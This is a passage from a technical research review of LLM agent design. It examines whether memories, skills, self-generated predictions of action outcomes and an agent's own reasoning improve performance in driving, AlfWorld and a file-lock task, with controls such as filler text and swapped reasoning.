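The lengths did not match perfectly either. The best filler used as many tokens per decision as TG-Mem, but TG-Mem uses many of its tokens in a separate step that builds the graph, so less of its text reaches the model when it chooses an action. A shorter filler, matched in length to the text the model receives at that point, scored 73%, which is still higher than both memories, but the differences could be due to chance.

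The filler seems to have worked by making the agent slow down more often. In the first five steps of a drive, the agent chose to slow down 33% of the time with no memory and 45% with the best filler. Caution is almost enough to avoid collisions on this task. A simple program that always slows down avoided them on 98% of drives, and so did the agent when its prompt included a 15-token instruction to drive defensively and slow down when uncertain.

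The ranking changes under a measure that penalizes slow driving. Jia and Li also counted the drives that had no collision, finished on time and maintained at least 90% of the no-memory agent's average speed. The DiLu version met this standard on 67% of drives, TG-Mem on 45%, the agent with no memory on 40% and the agent with the best filler on 29%. By this standard, the DiLu version's experience was far more useful than filler, at least with the first set of practice drives.

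### The best of ten pools

All of these memory results came from one pool of eight practice drives. Jia and Li then filled the memory from nine other pools and tested each on the same 100 drives. With these pools, the DiLu version avoided collisions on 11% to 37% of drives and TG-Mem on 8% to 48%, while the agent with no memory avoided them on 51%. The original pool gave both systems their best result of the ten. Averaged over all ten pools, each memory lowered the score by about 20 points.

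The researchers had not picked the pool for its score, but the published result would have looked the same if they had tried ten pools and reported the best. Picking the best of several pools can make a useless memory look good. Suppose the effect of memory varies from pool to pool, following a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten pools will then appear to help by about 15 points. Testing more drives with that pool doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty comes from which practice drives are in the pool.

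Jia and Li therefore treated each pool as a single observation. If a pool were as likely to help as to hurt, the chance that at most one of ten would help is

(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1024 ≈ 0.011

which is good evidence that these memories usually made the agent worse on this task. *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* reports a related problem, in which the gains from memory shrank when researchers repeated the runs and shuffled the order of the tasks. The default order had been acting as a kind of curriculum.

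The original pool may still have been useful. Over 100 drives, chance typically shifts a score by about 5 points, far less than the spread between the pools, so some pools probably contained better material than others. The results do not support a general claim that memory helps this agent, but a developer who can reliably recognize a good pool might benefit from using one.

The spread is also evidence that the content of the memories affected the driving. Every pool had the same format, so if only the presence of text mattered, the scores should have been similar. The effect is especially clear in a third design, in which a model condensed each pool into at most eight rules that the agent read before every decision. With the first five pools, the agent avoided collisions on 97% or 98% of drives. With five new ones, it scored 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%. The score closely followed how often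 the agent slowed down early in the drive, so the rules seem to have made it more or less cautious in general, depending on the practice drives.

The evidence comes from a simple simulator and a weak model. Llama 3.3 70B avoided collisions on at least 90% of drives with every method, so memory had little room to improve the results. How often the agent acts may also matter. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, the DiLu version scored 40 points higher than the version without memory when the agent acted every two seconds, but 30 points lower when it acted three times a second.

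### Skills made from successes and failures

Research on skills, which are written procedures, provides a partial control. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, collected successful and failed runs of the same tasks. They turned five runs at a time into either workflow notes, which keep much of the original detail, or a shorter skill in a standard format. The agents then attempted the tasks again. Two of the three benchmarks consist of command-line tasks, and the third, SkillsBench, covers a wider range.

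The table gives success rates in percent for guidance made entirely from successes or entirely from failures.

| Agent and benchmark | No guidance | Notes from successes | Skill from successes | Skill from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 44.5 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 52.5 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 43.0 |
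| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 62.3 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 55.2 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2 | 53.1 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

Agents given skills made from successes did better than agents given no guidance in every row, by 11 to 29 points, and agents given skills made from failures did worse in every row. Both kinds of skill have the same format and come from the same number of runs, so the format alone cannot explain the gain. But this is not a sham comparison, because a skill made from failures may contain bad advice, which could do more harm than useless text, and its length may differ. The agents also faced the same tasks the runs came from, so a skill made from five successes could contain most of a working solution.

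The form of the guidance also matters. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 15 points below its unaided score when given notes from five successful runs, but 16 points above it when given a skill made from the same runs. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the failed attempts and irrelevant exploration that remain in the notes. The agent could also open the skill as a file instead of having all of it in the prompt from the start, which may have contributed to the difference.

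### What the agents lacked and what they could use

The retail plans gave the agents an order of steps and, in at least one case, customer details they would otherwise have had to ask for. DeepSeek and Qwen seem to have used this information, while Kimi did no better with the plans than with shuffled words. Kimi and Qwen had equally low success rates without a plan, so a low starting rate does not explain Kimi's result. New information helps only if the model can act on it, and averaging over several models can make it hard to see that some can't.

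On AlfWorld, the records gave the agents commands and solutions that they could copy almost directly. The lessons had to be general enough to fit many tasks, which left little in them that the model didn't already know. This is probably why the agents relied on the records and not the lessons, rather than a general inability to use short texts. The driving rules were also short, and they affected the agent a great deal.

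The driving agent, by contrast, did respond to its memories, which gave it information about drives that it could not otherwise have had. But what it had learned on eight drives often made it too bold or too timid on the next hundred. Lessons that agents ignore probably need to be more specific. If an agent follows its memories and does worse, making them more noticeable would add to the harm, and the developer needs a better way to choose what goes into them.

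An agent may fail even when its prompt contains the right information. In another of Jia and Li's tests, the car ahead sometimes taps its brakes twice and then brakes hard. The agent had no memory system, but its prompt contained its recent observations, including both taps. It avoided a collision on all 20 of the dangerous drives, but drove too slowly to reach the target on any of them. It was also too slow on 11 of the 20 harmless drives. A scripted driver that was told which kind of car it was following passed every time. Better memory retrieval would probably not have helped the agent, because the observations it needed were already in its prompt.

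## Comparing notes about what each action would do

Some agents write guidance for themselves just before they act. They list a few possible actions, predict what each would do, score them and carry out the best. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of these agents, calls this pattern "propose–simulate–score". Developers usually credit the pattern's success to the model's ability to predict how the environment will respond.

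Chen and Chen tested this on AlfWorld by keeping the scoring procedure fixed and changing only the note attached to each action. On single decisions, notes with the action's true result helped the agent, but notes with its own prediction did not. Over full games, its predictions helped about as much as the true results, even though most of the target objects mentioned in the predictions weren't there.

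### What earlier tests removed

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an agent of this kind for websites. On 100 tasks, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 26% to 37%. In a separate test on shopping tasks, most of the gain disappeared when the agent scored the actions without predictions. But removing the predictions also removed all the text about each action, so the loss could come from the missing predictions or from having no description at all.

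Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Web Agents with World Models*, that GPT-4o picked the right one of ten possible actions on a website 53% of the time, and 73% when it also saw the page that each action would lead to. Yet an agent that used GPT-4o-mini's own predictions of what each action would do succeeded on 17.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 18.0% without predictions. It succeeded on 22.0% with predictions from a model trained to make them.

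### Scoring an action and grading the choice

In Chen and Chen's procedure, the model rates each possible action from 1 to 9 after reading the task, the recent history and the note. The score is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives to each digit:

sₖ = Σ r × p(r | h, aₖ, nₖ), summed over r = 1 to 9

where h is the history, aₖ is the action and nₖ is its note. If the model gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the score is 7.4. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The same model writes the predictions and rates the actions, as in WebDreamer.

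To grade the choice, Chen and Chen used Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that finds the shortest solution from any point in the game. The cost of an action is

Q*(s, a) = 1 + the length of the shortest plan after taking action a in state s

and a choice is correct if no other action on offer has a lower cost. Suppose the agent is holding the dirty knife at a countertop. It needs four commands: go to the sink, clean the knife, return to a countertop and put it down. Going to the sink leaves three, so its cost is 4. Trying to clean the knife at the countertop changes nothing and leaves all four, so its cost is 5.

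The dataset contains 1,590 decisions from 267 games. The planner played these games with occasional random moves, so the decisions include recoverable mistakes. Each decision offered four actions: the planner's choice, two others that the game would accept, and one that would fail. Picking at random would be correct about 26% of the time.

### The nine conditions

| Note | Content | What it isolates |
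|---|---|---|
| None | The action alone | Baseline |
| Generic text | A neutral sentence cut to the length of the model's prediction | Length |
| Intent | The purpose of the action, with no prediction | Describing the action |
| Self-simulation | The model's prediction of the game's reply | Predicting the result |
| Shuffled simulation | The model's prediction for a different action | The match between prediction and action |
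| True next state | The game's actual reply | Perfect knowledge of the next step |
| True dynamics | The actual reply with lists of visible objects hidden | Knowing whether the action works, but not what it reveals |
| Shuffled true state | The actual reply to a different action | Whether the scorer depends on a correct match |
| Flipped outcome | A failure message if the action works, a success message if it fails | Whether the scorer follows the stated result |

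The next table gives the percentage of correct choices for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.8-27B with its thinking mode off, and Gemma 4 31B.

| Note | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Intent | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Self-simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Shuffled simulation | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True next state | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
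| True dynamics | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Shuffled true state | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Flipped outcome | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

The scorers clearly used the notes, since true results raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points and shuffled or flipped results lowered it by 7.5 to 11.5. The models' own predictions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, about the same as generic text. This null result is easier to interpret than most because the same scorers responded to both good and bad notes.

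One of Llama's decisions shows how a prediction can mislead. The task was to look at a CD under a desk lamp, and the agent had just seen the CD at the garbage can where it was standing. Without notes, it scored taking the CD, the correct action, at 7.34 and going to the garbage can, which was useless because it was already there, at 6.82. Its prediction for the useless move described arriving and finding the CD. This raised the move's score to 7.47, above the score for taking the CD. The game would actually have replied "Nothing happens", and with that reply as the note, the move's score fell to 5.04.

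The results also depend on how the model scores the actions. When Gemma saw all four actions at once and named the best, it was correct 63.6% of the time without notes, 70.3% with generic text and 69.2% with its own predictions. Its accuracy was higher with statements of intent (79.2%) than with true results (74.5%). Chen and Chen set these scores aside because Gemma was much weaker in this format, but the gain from generic text shows that length alone can sometimes matter.

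### Why the predictions added nothing

The most important part of a prediction was whether the action would work. Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found similar optimism outside AlfWorld, in the strategy game Diplomacy, where plans did better in a model's simulation than in the real game.

Qwen and Gemma were much more accurate, predicting success for only 25% and 27% of the failing actions. But their scorers already avoided most of these actions, choosing them in fewer than 4% of decisions even without notes. Both models were also more accurate when their predictions were less needed, predicting failure at least 80% of the time when the scorer already ranked the failing action last and about 62% of the time when it did not.

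If this account is right, predictions from a better-informed model should help. With Qwen's predictions, Llama chose correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% without notes and 66.5% with its own predictions. Gemma, which was already about as well informed as Qwen about which actions would work, gained nothing from Qwen's predictions. Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models. These results are good evidence that a note's value at a single decision depends on whether it adds information the scorer lacks.

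Correcting only the predictions of success or failure raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama and by just over 2 for the others. A simulator can therefore get many details wrong and still be useful if it predicts the important ones correctly. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) gives an example from a different planning task, in which two simulators with almost equal total error led to success rates 60 points apart.

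The gain from true results probably overstates what better predictions could achieve. The planner knows where every object is, so if an agent is looking for a watch among several closed drawers, only opening the right drawer counts as correct. The true result reveals the watch, which reasoning could not do. In the 572 decisions where the correct action was to visit or open a place the agent had not yet seen, the true results raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points. With the visible objects hidden, the overall gain for Qwen and Gemma was only about 2.5 points.

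### The same notes over full games

Chen and Chen then had Qwen and Gemma play the 134 test games, with up to 40 steps each. Before each step, the model proposed eight actions, and the procedure kept the four most common distinct ones. They also added a note describing what the agent had last seen at the place it was considering, or indicating that it hadn't been there. In the table, revisits are the share of moves that returned to a place the agent had already visited.

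| Note | Qwen success (%) | Qwen average steps | Qwen revisits (%) | Gemma success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring, most likely action | 74.6 | 17.4 | 51 | 77.6 |
| Scoring without notes | 81.3 | 17.3 | 39 | 70.9 |
| Intent | 86.6 | 15.8 | 31 | 73.9 |
| Recalled observation | 87.3 | 14.7 | 29 | 72.4 |
| Self-simulation | 90.3 | 13.7 | 32 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled simulation | 76.1 | 20.8 | 40 | not tested |
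| True next state | 88.8 | 12.7 | 35 | 77.6 |

Qwen solved 12 more games with its own predictions than with no notes. It solved 10 more with true results and 8 more with recalled observations. Shuffling the predictions lowered success by 14.2 points compared with leaving them in place, so each prediction had to be about the right action.

Qwen's advantage with its own predictions over true results is only two games, from one run with each note, so it doesn't show that predictions are better. The agent with true results also finished faster. The near tie is still surprising, because performance at single decisions differed so much between the two notes.

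Gemma's gain of 6.0 points mostly offset a loss caused by the scoring procedure itself. Gemma won nine fewer games when it scored actions without notes than when it simply took its most likely action, and adding its own predictions raised the total by eight. A developer using Gemma would have done just as well by leaving out the scoring procedure, and would not have needed to generate a prediction for every action.

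### How a mostly wrong prediction can help

A prediction that the watch is on the dresser may be wrong about this room but still reflect a sensible belief about where people keep watches. When Qwen followed a prediction that the target object was in a place it had not yet visited, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% of first visits without notes. If every place had the same chance of holding the object, an agent would need an average of about six visits at 16% and three at 32%.

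This overstates the benefit, because the agent followed such predictions only some of the time. Over all first visits, its success rate rose only from 16% to 19%. The agent also made fewer repeat visits, which probably explains part of the improvement.

In one game, Qwen had to find a watch and put it on a safe. Without notes, it checked twelve shelves, two cabinets and the safe, then checked all twelve shelves again and failed. With its own predictions as notes, it first predicted a watch on an armchair and on a dresser. The armchair had none, and Qwen never went to the dresser, which did have one. But it kept searching more likely places, found a watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps.

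When decisions are scored one at a time, a wrong guess like the armchair counts as a full error. In a game, it may waste only a step or two before the agent looks elsewhere. The two tests also used different situations. Half of the single decisions came from the first three steps of a game that a planner was mostly playing, so the agent had little history to draw on and few chances to repeat itself. In full games, it faced the consequences of its own earlier choices, including loops that a planner would rarely enter.

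Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between prediction accuracy and task success in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*. On ScienceWorld, clearing a simulator's memory lowered the share of exactly correct predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a separate test, clearing the memory between tasks lowered the agents' success rate by only 1.1 points. Those agents had five attempts at each task and kept the memory between attempts, which may have reduced the effect.

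### Is restatement the right explanation?

Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions help by restating the model's own knowledge where it is needed. At a single decision, the scorer already uses that knowledge. Later in a game, a scorer given only an action's name has to find the relevant information in a long history, whereas the note states it directly.

Repeating information can help a language model. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repeating the whole prompt improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, and made none worse. Qwen's success with recalled observations also fits the explanation, since those notes contained no predictions.

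But in this experiment, the model saw only the task, the opening description and up to the last ten steps when it proposed actions, wrote notes or scored. In the watch game, Qwen's first visit to shelf 1 was no longer among those ten steps when it returned there, so a prediction written from them could not have restated that visit. The predictions probably helped in that game by steering the early search toward likely places, which fits a narrower version of the explanation that involves general knowledge but not memory.

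The recalled observations may have worked differently, by adding information rather than restating it. If they came from the full record of the game, as their description suggests, they included facts that were no longer in the scorer's input. In *RLiD* (2026), small trained agents that saw only their last two steps kept returning to the same few places in AlfWorld and left nearby cabinets closed. Adding a list of visited and unvisited places raised their success rate from 91.8% to 97.8%. A fairer test of restatement would take the recalled observations only from the ten steps in the scorer's input.

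Extra computation is also a possible explanation. Chen and Chen did not run the generic text in full games, so they did not measure how much Qwen gained there just from reading more words before each rating. Statements of intent, which contain neither predictions nor recalled facts, added 7 of the 12 games. The shuffled predictions show that wrong notes do harm, but that harm could hide a benefit from length.

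The notes might also help just by breaking loops. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, found that training can break loops without giving a model accurate knowledge of the environment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict AlfWorld's replies, which raised its success rate from 11.5% to 37.3%. Training on replies paired with the wrong actions raised the rate to 34.6%, which is 89% of the gain. In both cases, the share of steps spent in loops fell from about 25% to 3% or less. In Chen and Chen's games, however, shuffled predictions did not reduce revisits. Recalled observations reduced revisits more than the model's own predictions did, but the model solved fewer games with them. Breaking loops is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

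Restating information also has mixed effects in agents that don't score each action separately. *StateAct* (2024) had several models write extra lines before each AlfWorld command. Restating the goal raised the average success rate from 51% to 63%, while stating the agent's location, inventory and visited places left it at 51%. But when Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B state only the goal, the model did no better than it did without thoughts. Restatement may work better in Chen and Chen's procedure because each note is about one action.

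### Predictions in other agents

In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agent drafted one action, read a prediction of its result and could then revise the action. On AlfWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 49.3% of tasks without predictions, between 38.8% and 43.3% with three kinds of unfiltered prediction, and 50.8% when it saw only high-confidence predictions. Chae and colleagues' agent succeeded on 11.6% of map tasks without predictions, 13.4% when it used predictions to revise one action, and 22.3% when it used them to score several actions. Predictions may be useful because they let the agent compare actions, although the scoring agent also had more actions to choose from.

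Predicting more steps ahead does not necessarily help. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer's advantage shrank when it predicted two or three steps instead of one. The model invented convenient next steps that might not exist on the predicted page, so every action seemed to lead somewhere promising and the actions were hard for the scorer to tell apart. Chen and Chen tested only one step ahead, in a game that always responds to the same action in the same way, so their results may not carry over to longer predictions or less predictable environments.

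Accurate predictions are of little use to an agent that doesn't request them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues let agents test actions in an exact copy of the environment before taking them. Some agents used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and most models did worse on average when they had access to it. In Chen and Chen's procedure, every action the agent scores comes with a note, so the agent doesn't choose whether to get one.

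## Replacing the reasoning the agent writes itself

Most agents write a thought and then a command, with no separate procedure that attaches a note to each possible action. The most direct way to test whether the command depends on the thought is to stop the agent between the two, replace the thought and let it continue. The history stays the same, so a consistent change in the command must come from the new thought.

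Kim and colleagues replaced an agent's reasoning at one moment in one AlfWorld game, while Mouseli and Moayedi did so at hundreds of decisions, in a task where a program can check every command. In their main test, an agent running on Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file after writing its own reasoning. When they gave it reasoning that treated the file as unlocked, it moved the file about as often as when the file was unlocked.

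### The file-lock task

The agent manages three log files and a report by typing one command at a time. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive folder, leave locked files alone, and make sure the report is locked at the end. The first message lists the locked files. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file. A message then gives the file's name but not whether it is now locked. An episode lasts at most eight turns.

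Suppose beta.log starts out locked, and the agent later receives a message that the job has switched its lock. The file is now unlocked, so the agent should archive it. A second switch would lock it again. In general, a file's current state is its last known state, flipped once for each switch since then. The prompt always contains enough information to work this out, but the agent has to combine messages from different turns or use a turn to check the file.

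The main measure is the violation rate:

V = attempts to move or delete a locked file / attempts to move or delete any file

where both counts include only files that are still in the logs folder.

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were trained to write reasoning in a marked block before they reply. The researchers could switch this block off without changing the weights. Unlike ReAct, the main runs used no worked examples, so the agent could not improve by copying a similar solution.

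### Writing new reasoning and keeping old reasoning

A thought could help the agent choose its next command, or it could help several turns later, when the model reads it again. The standard prompt format for these models deletes old reasoning before each new turn. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore compared an agent that wrote no reasoning with two that did, one whose old reasoning they deleted and one whose old reasoning they kept. Every agent still saw all its earlier commands and the replies to them. The two effects are:

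gain from writing = V(no reasoning) − V(new reasoning, old deleted)

gain from keeping = V(new reasoning, old deleted) − V(new reasoning, old kept)

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| New reasoning, old deleted | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| New reasoning, old kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Gain from writing | 20.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Gain from keeping | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |

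With Qwen3-8B, the agents that reasoned archived about 1.4 log files per episode, compared with 0.8 for the agent that didn't reason, and completed the whole task about 75% of the time, compared with 44%. So they did not avoid violations by doing less.

Keeping old reasoning could reduce violations only slightly, because writing new reasoning had already removed most of them. In episodes twice as long, with seven switches instead of three, keeping old reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also raised Qwen3.5-9B's task success from 53% to 65%. Much of that improvement seems to come from the agent more often locking the report before the end.

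Old reasoning was much more useful to an agent that wrote none of its own. The researchers took 400 saved decisions for each model and had the agent choose a command without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B made 21 violations when it saw only its past commands and the replies, and five when it also saw its old reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, violations fell from 39 to five. Some of this reduction came from caution, as Qwen3.5-9B correctly moved 24 log files when it relied on old reasoning, compared with 67 when it wrote new reasoning and had no old reasoning to read.

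The content of the old text mattered too. Most of the old replies contained short notes outside the reasoning block, and those notes alone lowered the number of violations to six for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen3.5-9B. When the researchers replaced each note with the word "Noted." repeated to the same number of characters, Qwen3-8B committed 21 violations, slightly more than the 18 it committed with no notes in the same set of runs. Qwen3.5-9B committed 26, compared with 39 without notes, so the filler gave it about a third of the benefit of the real notes.

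Notes can also become false. In 75 saved histories for each model, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then the background job locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could read its notes, but in only 10 when it could not. New reasoning helps the agent take account of a change, but the agent can still miscount. When Qwen3-8B wrote new reasoning and could read its notes, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the job had also switched that file earlier in the episode, and the agent's reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. In a further set of runs, numbering the announcements and telling the agent that each was a separate event reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

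### When old reasoning keeps the agent reasoning

The small gain from keeping old reasoning depends on the prompt format. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran Qwen3-8B with a plain-text prompt closer to ReAct's. This prompt began with a short solved example containing one sentence of reasoning before each command. The agent's violation rate was 27.1% without reasoning and 17.7% when it could reason but the researchers deleted its old reasoning. Keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by about 10 more points, to 7.6%.

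The likely cause is that the agent copied the pattern in its history, as the agents in Bhambri and colleagues' study did. It wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of its turns when the history showed only commands, compared with 13% when the history contained reasoning. The old reasoning seems to have helped largely by giving the agent a pattern to continue.

The effect also varies between models. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested eight models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where an agent calls software tools to carry out a series of user requests. They deleted the reasoning from earlier requests but kept the reasoning for the current request and all the calls and results. Qwen3-8B succeeded 34.4% of the time with its old reasoning and 34.9% without it. Baichuan-M2-32B fell from 51.8%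 to 0.5%. R1-Distill-14B improved from 0.9% to 4.9%, though it failed almost every task either way.

Lost information does not easily explain Baichuan's collapse, because the model could still see everything it had done. In one example, it made a single call and then stopped. Li and colleagues suggest that old reasoning gives some models continuity, which fits this behavior better than the idea that models look up facts in their old reasoning. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B's success rate stayed between 53% and 56.5% whether the researchers deleted none, some or all of its old reasoning.

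Other reports are more favorable to keeping reasoning from earlier turns. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports improvements of roughly 3% to 5% for Qwen3-8B and its 4-billion-parameter counterpart on the same leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. For Qwen3-8B, this conflicts with the result from Li and colleagues, whose 95% interval allows a benefit of at most 2.2 points. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on models designed to carry their reasoning from turn to turn, describes consistent gains, especially in web research and software engineering. A model trained to build on its earlier reasoning may well need it more. The half-point gain in the file-lock task comes from one model in short episodes, so developers should measure the effect on their own model before deleting earlier reasoning.

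### Five versions of the same thought

Agents with and without reasoning differ in how much they compute before each command, and they end up in different situations because their earlier commands differ. Mouseli and Moayedi dealt with both problems by taking 400 saved prompts for each model and completing each one with five versions of the thought:

- **No reasoning:** an empty block.
- **Filler:** as many dots as the agent's own reasoning had tokens.
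- **Borrowed reasoning:** what the same model wrote in a different episode.
- **State table:** an empty block, then a correct list of every file's lock and location.
- **Own reasoning:** what the model wrote for this prompt.

Borrowed reasoning is the most useful control here because it is fluent, concerns the same task, has the model's usual style, and is wrong only about the current situation. The table gives the number of violations and attempts, and the violation rate per attempt and per 100 prompts.

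| Thought | Qwen3-8B violations / attempts | Per attempt | Per 100 prompts | Qwen3.5-9B violations / attempts | Per attempt | Per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 21 / 43 | 49% | 5.3 | 21 / 52 | 40% | 5.3 |
| Filler | 27 / 58 | 47% | 6.8 | 21 / 53 | 40% | 5.3 |
| Borrowed reasoning | 23 / 28 | 82% | 5.8 | 10 / 25 | 40% | 2.5 |
| State table | 32 / 101 | 32% | 8.0 | 20 / 128 | 16% | 5.0 |
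| Own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6% | 0.8 | 2 / 46 | 4% | 0.5 |

Only the model's own reasoning nearly eliminated violations. Filler dots had no clear effect, so extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit. However, these models had not practiced using dots, and Pfau and colleagues found that a model may have to learn to compute with them. Borrowed reasoning is better evidence because it was ordinary reasoning about the same task, yet it didn't lower the violation rate per attempt for either model. The benefit must therefore depend on the content of the reasoning about this particular history.

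Unlike a supplied plan, the agent's own reasoning gives it no new facts, because everything in that reasoning comes from the prompt or from what the model already knows. The reasoning adds the result of working through the history, written down where the model can use it for the next command. Content and computation are hard to separate here because computation produces the useful content.

### Why a correct table was not enough

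Measured by the rate per attempt, a correct table of the locks gave about 40% of the benefit of reasoning for Qwen3-8B and 69% for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models still tried to move files that the table listed as locked, which suggests that keeping track of the locks was not their only difficulty.

Violations per prompt are a worse measure than violations per attempt because they also depend on how many attempts the agent makes. With borrowed reasoning, Qwen3-8B issued a "move" command 148 times instead of 79, and checked a file's lock 18 times instead of 155. Its violation rate per attempt fell, but it made more than twice as many attempts, so violations rose from 21 to 32. Qwen3.5-9B's rate per attempt stayed at 40%, but it made only about half as many attempts with borrowed reasoning, so its violations also halved.

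Both measures are needed. The rate per attempt measures how reliably the agent picks a permitted file once it decides to move one. The number per prompt measures how much harm the agent does overall, but an agent can improve that number by doing nothing. The agent's own reasoning improved both without a large change in the number of attempts, so this result is much more convincing than the one for the table.

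The agent's ordinary mistakes also suggest that tracking was not its main problem. In the full episodes without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 violations involving log files. In 106 of them, the latest message about the file's state listed it as locked and the job had not switched it since, so the agent broke the rule even though the correct state was visible to it. Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning also helps the agent connect a file's state to the commands the task allows.

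The table was an imperfect control because it came after the thought block instead of inside it and was probably far shorter than Qwen3-8B's own reasoning, which had a median length of 1,717 tokens. Adding filler after the table would test whether the agent needed both the facts and more computation, while adding one sentence that named a permitted command would test whether it needed a conclusion.

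### Reasoning for the opposite lock state

Borrowed reasoning can differ from the agent's own in many ways, so the researchers ran a more precise test with two copies of a saved prompt. The copies differed only in whether the first message listed a certain log file as locked or unlocked, and nothing later in the history mentioned that file's lock. The model wrote reasoning for each copy, and the researchers then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

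| State of the file in the history | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B moves the file (of 114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moves the file (of 104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| Locked | Its own | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked copy | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| Unlocked | Its own | 45 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked and the reasoning matched the history. In the remaining pairs, the agent chose another command first even with matching reasoning. The swapped reasoning therefore had almost the largest effect it could have had. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the lock in the history affected whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

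The researchers' selection of these prompts excluded cases where the original agent went on to act on that file, which made the sample somewhat unusual. They later built new pairs without this restriction. Given reasoning for the unlocked copy, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 59 of 122 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 155 of 303. With their own reasoning, neither model moved it in any pair. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result in a grid world, where transplanting part of another run's reasoning shifted the agent toward that run's action.

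### An exception after the lock changes

In those pairs, the file's lock never changed, so the agent only had to read it. In other pairs, the background job switched the lock once before the decision, so the agent had to work out that the current state was the opposite of the one in the first message. The next table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file, by whether the file was locked or unlocked at the time of the decision.

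| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, locked | Qwen3-8B, unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, locked | Qwen3.5-9B, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other copy | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Qwen3-8B had 122 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B had 303. Without reasoning, both models acted as if the first message were still true, moving the file more often when it was now locked than when it was not. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning corrected this, and swapping the reasoning reversed its behavior again.

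Qwen3.5-9B was different. Its own reasoning cut unsafe moves from 98 to seven but didn't make the agent more likely to move a file that was now unlocked, and swapping the reasoning changed little. The agent moved the file in 12 pairs with reasoning written for the unlocked copy and in seven with reasoning written for the locked copy, whichever history it had. Its behavior may still have followed the reasoning, but the two texts led to nearly the same behavior, so swapping them could not have much effect. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the model ignores its reasoning once a lock has changed, because a swap can test that only if the two texts recommend different actions.

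### Editing the facts but leaving the plan

The agent's reasoning about locks usually contains both facts ("beta.log is locked") and a plan ("so I will check gamma.log first"). To see which the agent follows, Mouseli and Moayedi returned to the pairs in which the lock never changed and reversed only the reasoning's explicit statements about the file's lock. As a control, they put the same words in capital letters, which changes the tokens but not the meaning.

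The edit changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models. For histories in which the file was locked, it did raise the log-probability of the command to move the file, by 28% as much as the full swap did for Qwen3-8B and 23% as much for Qwen3.5-9B.

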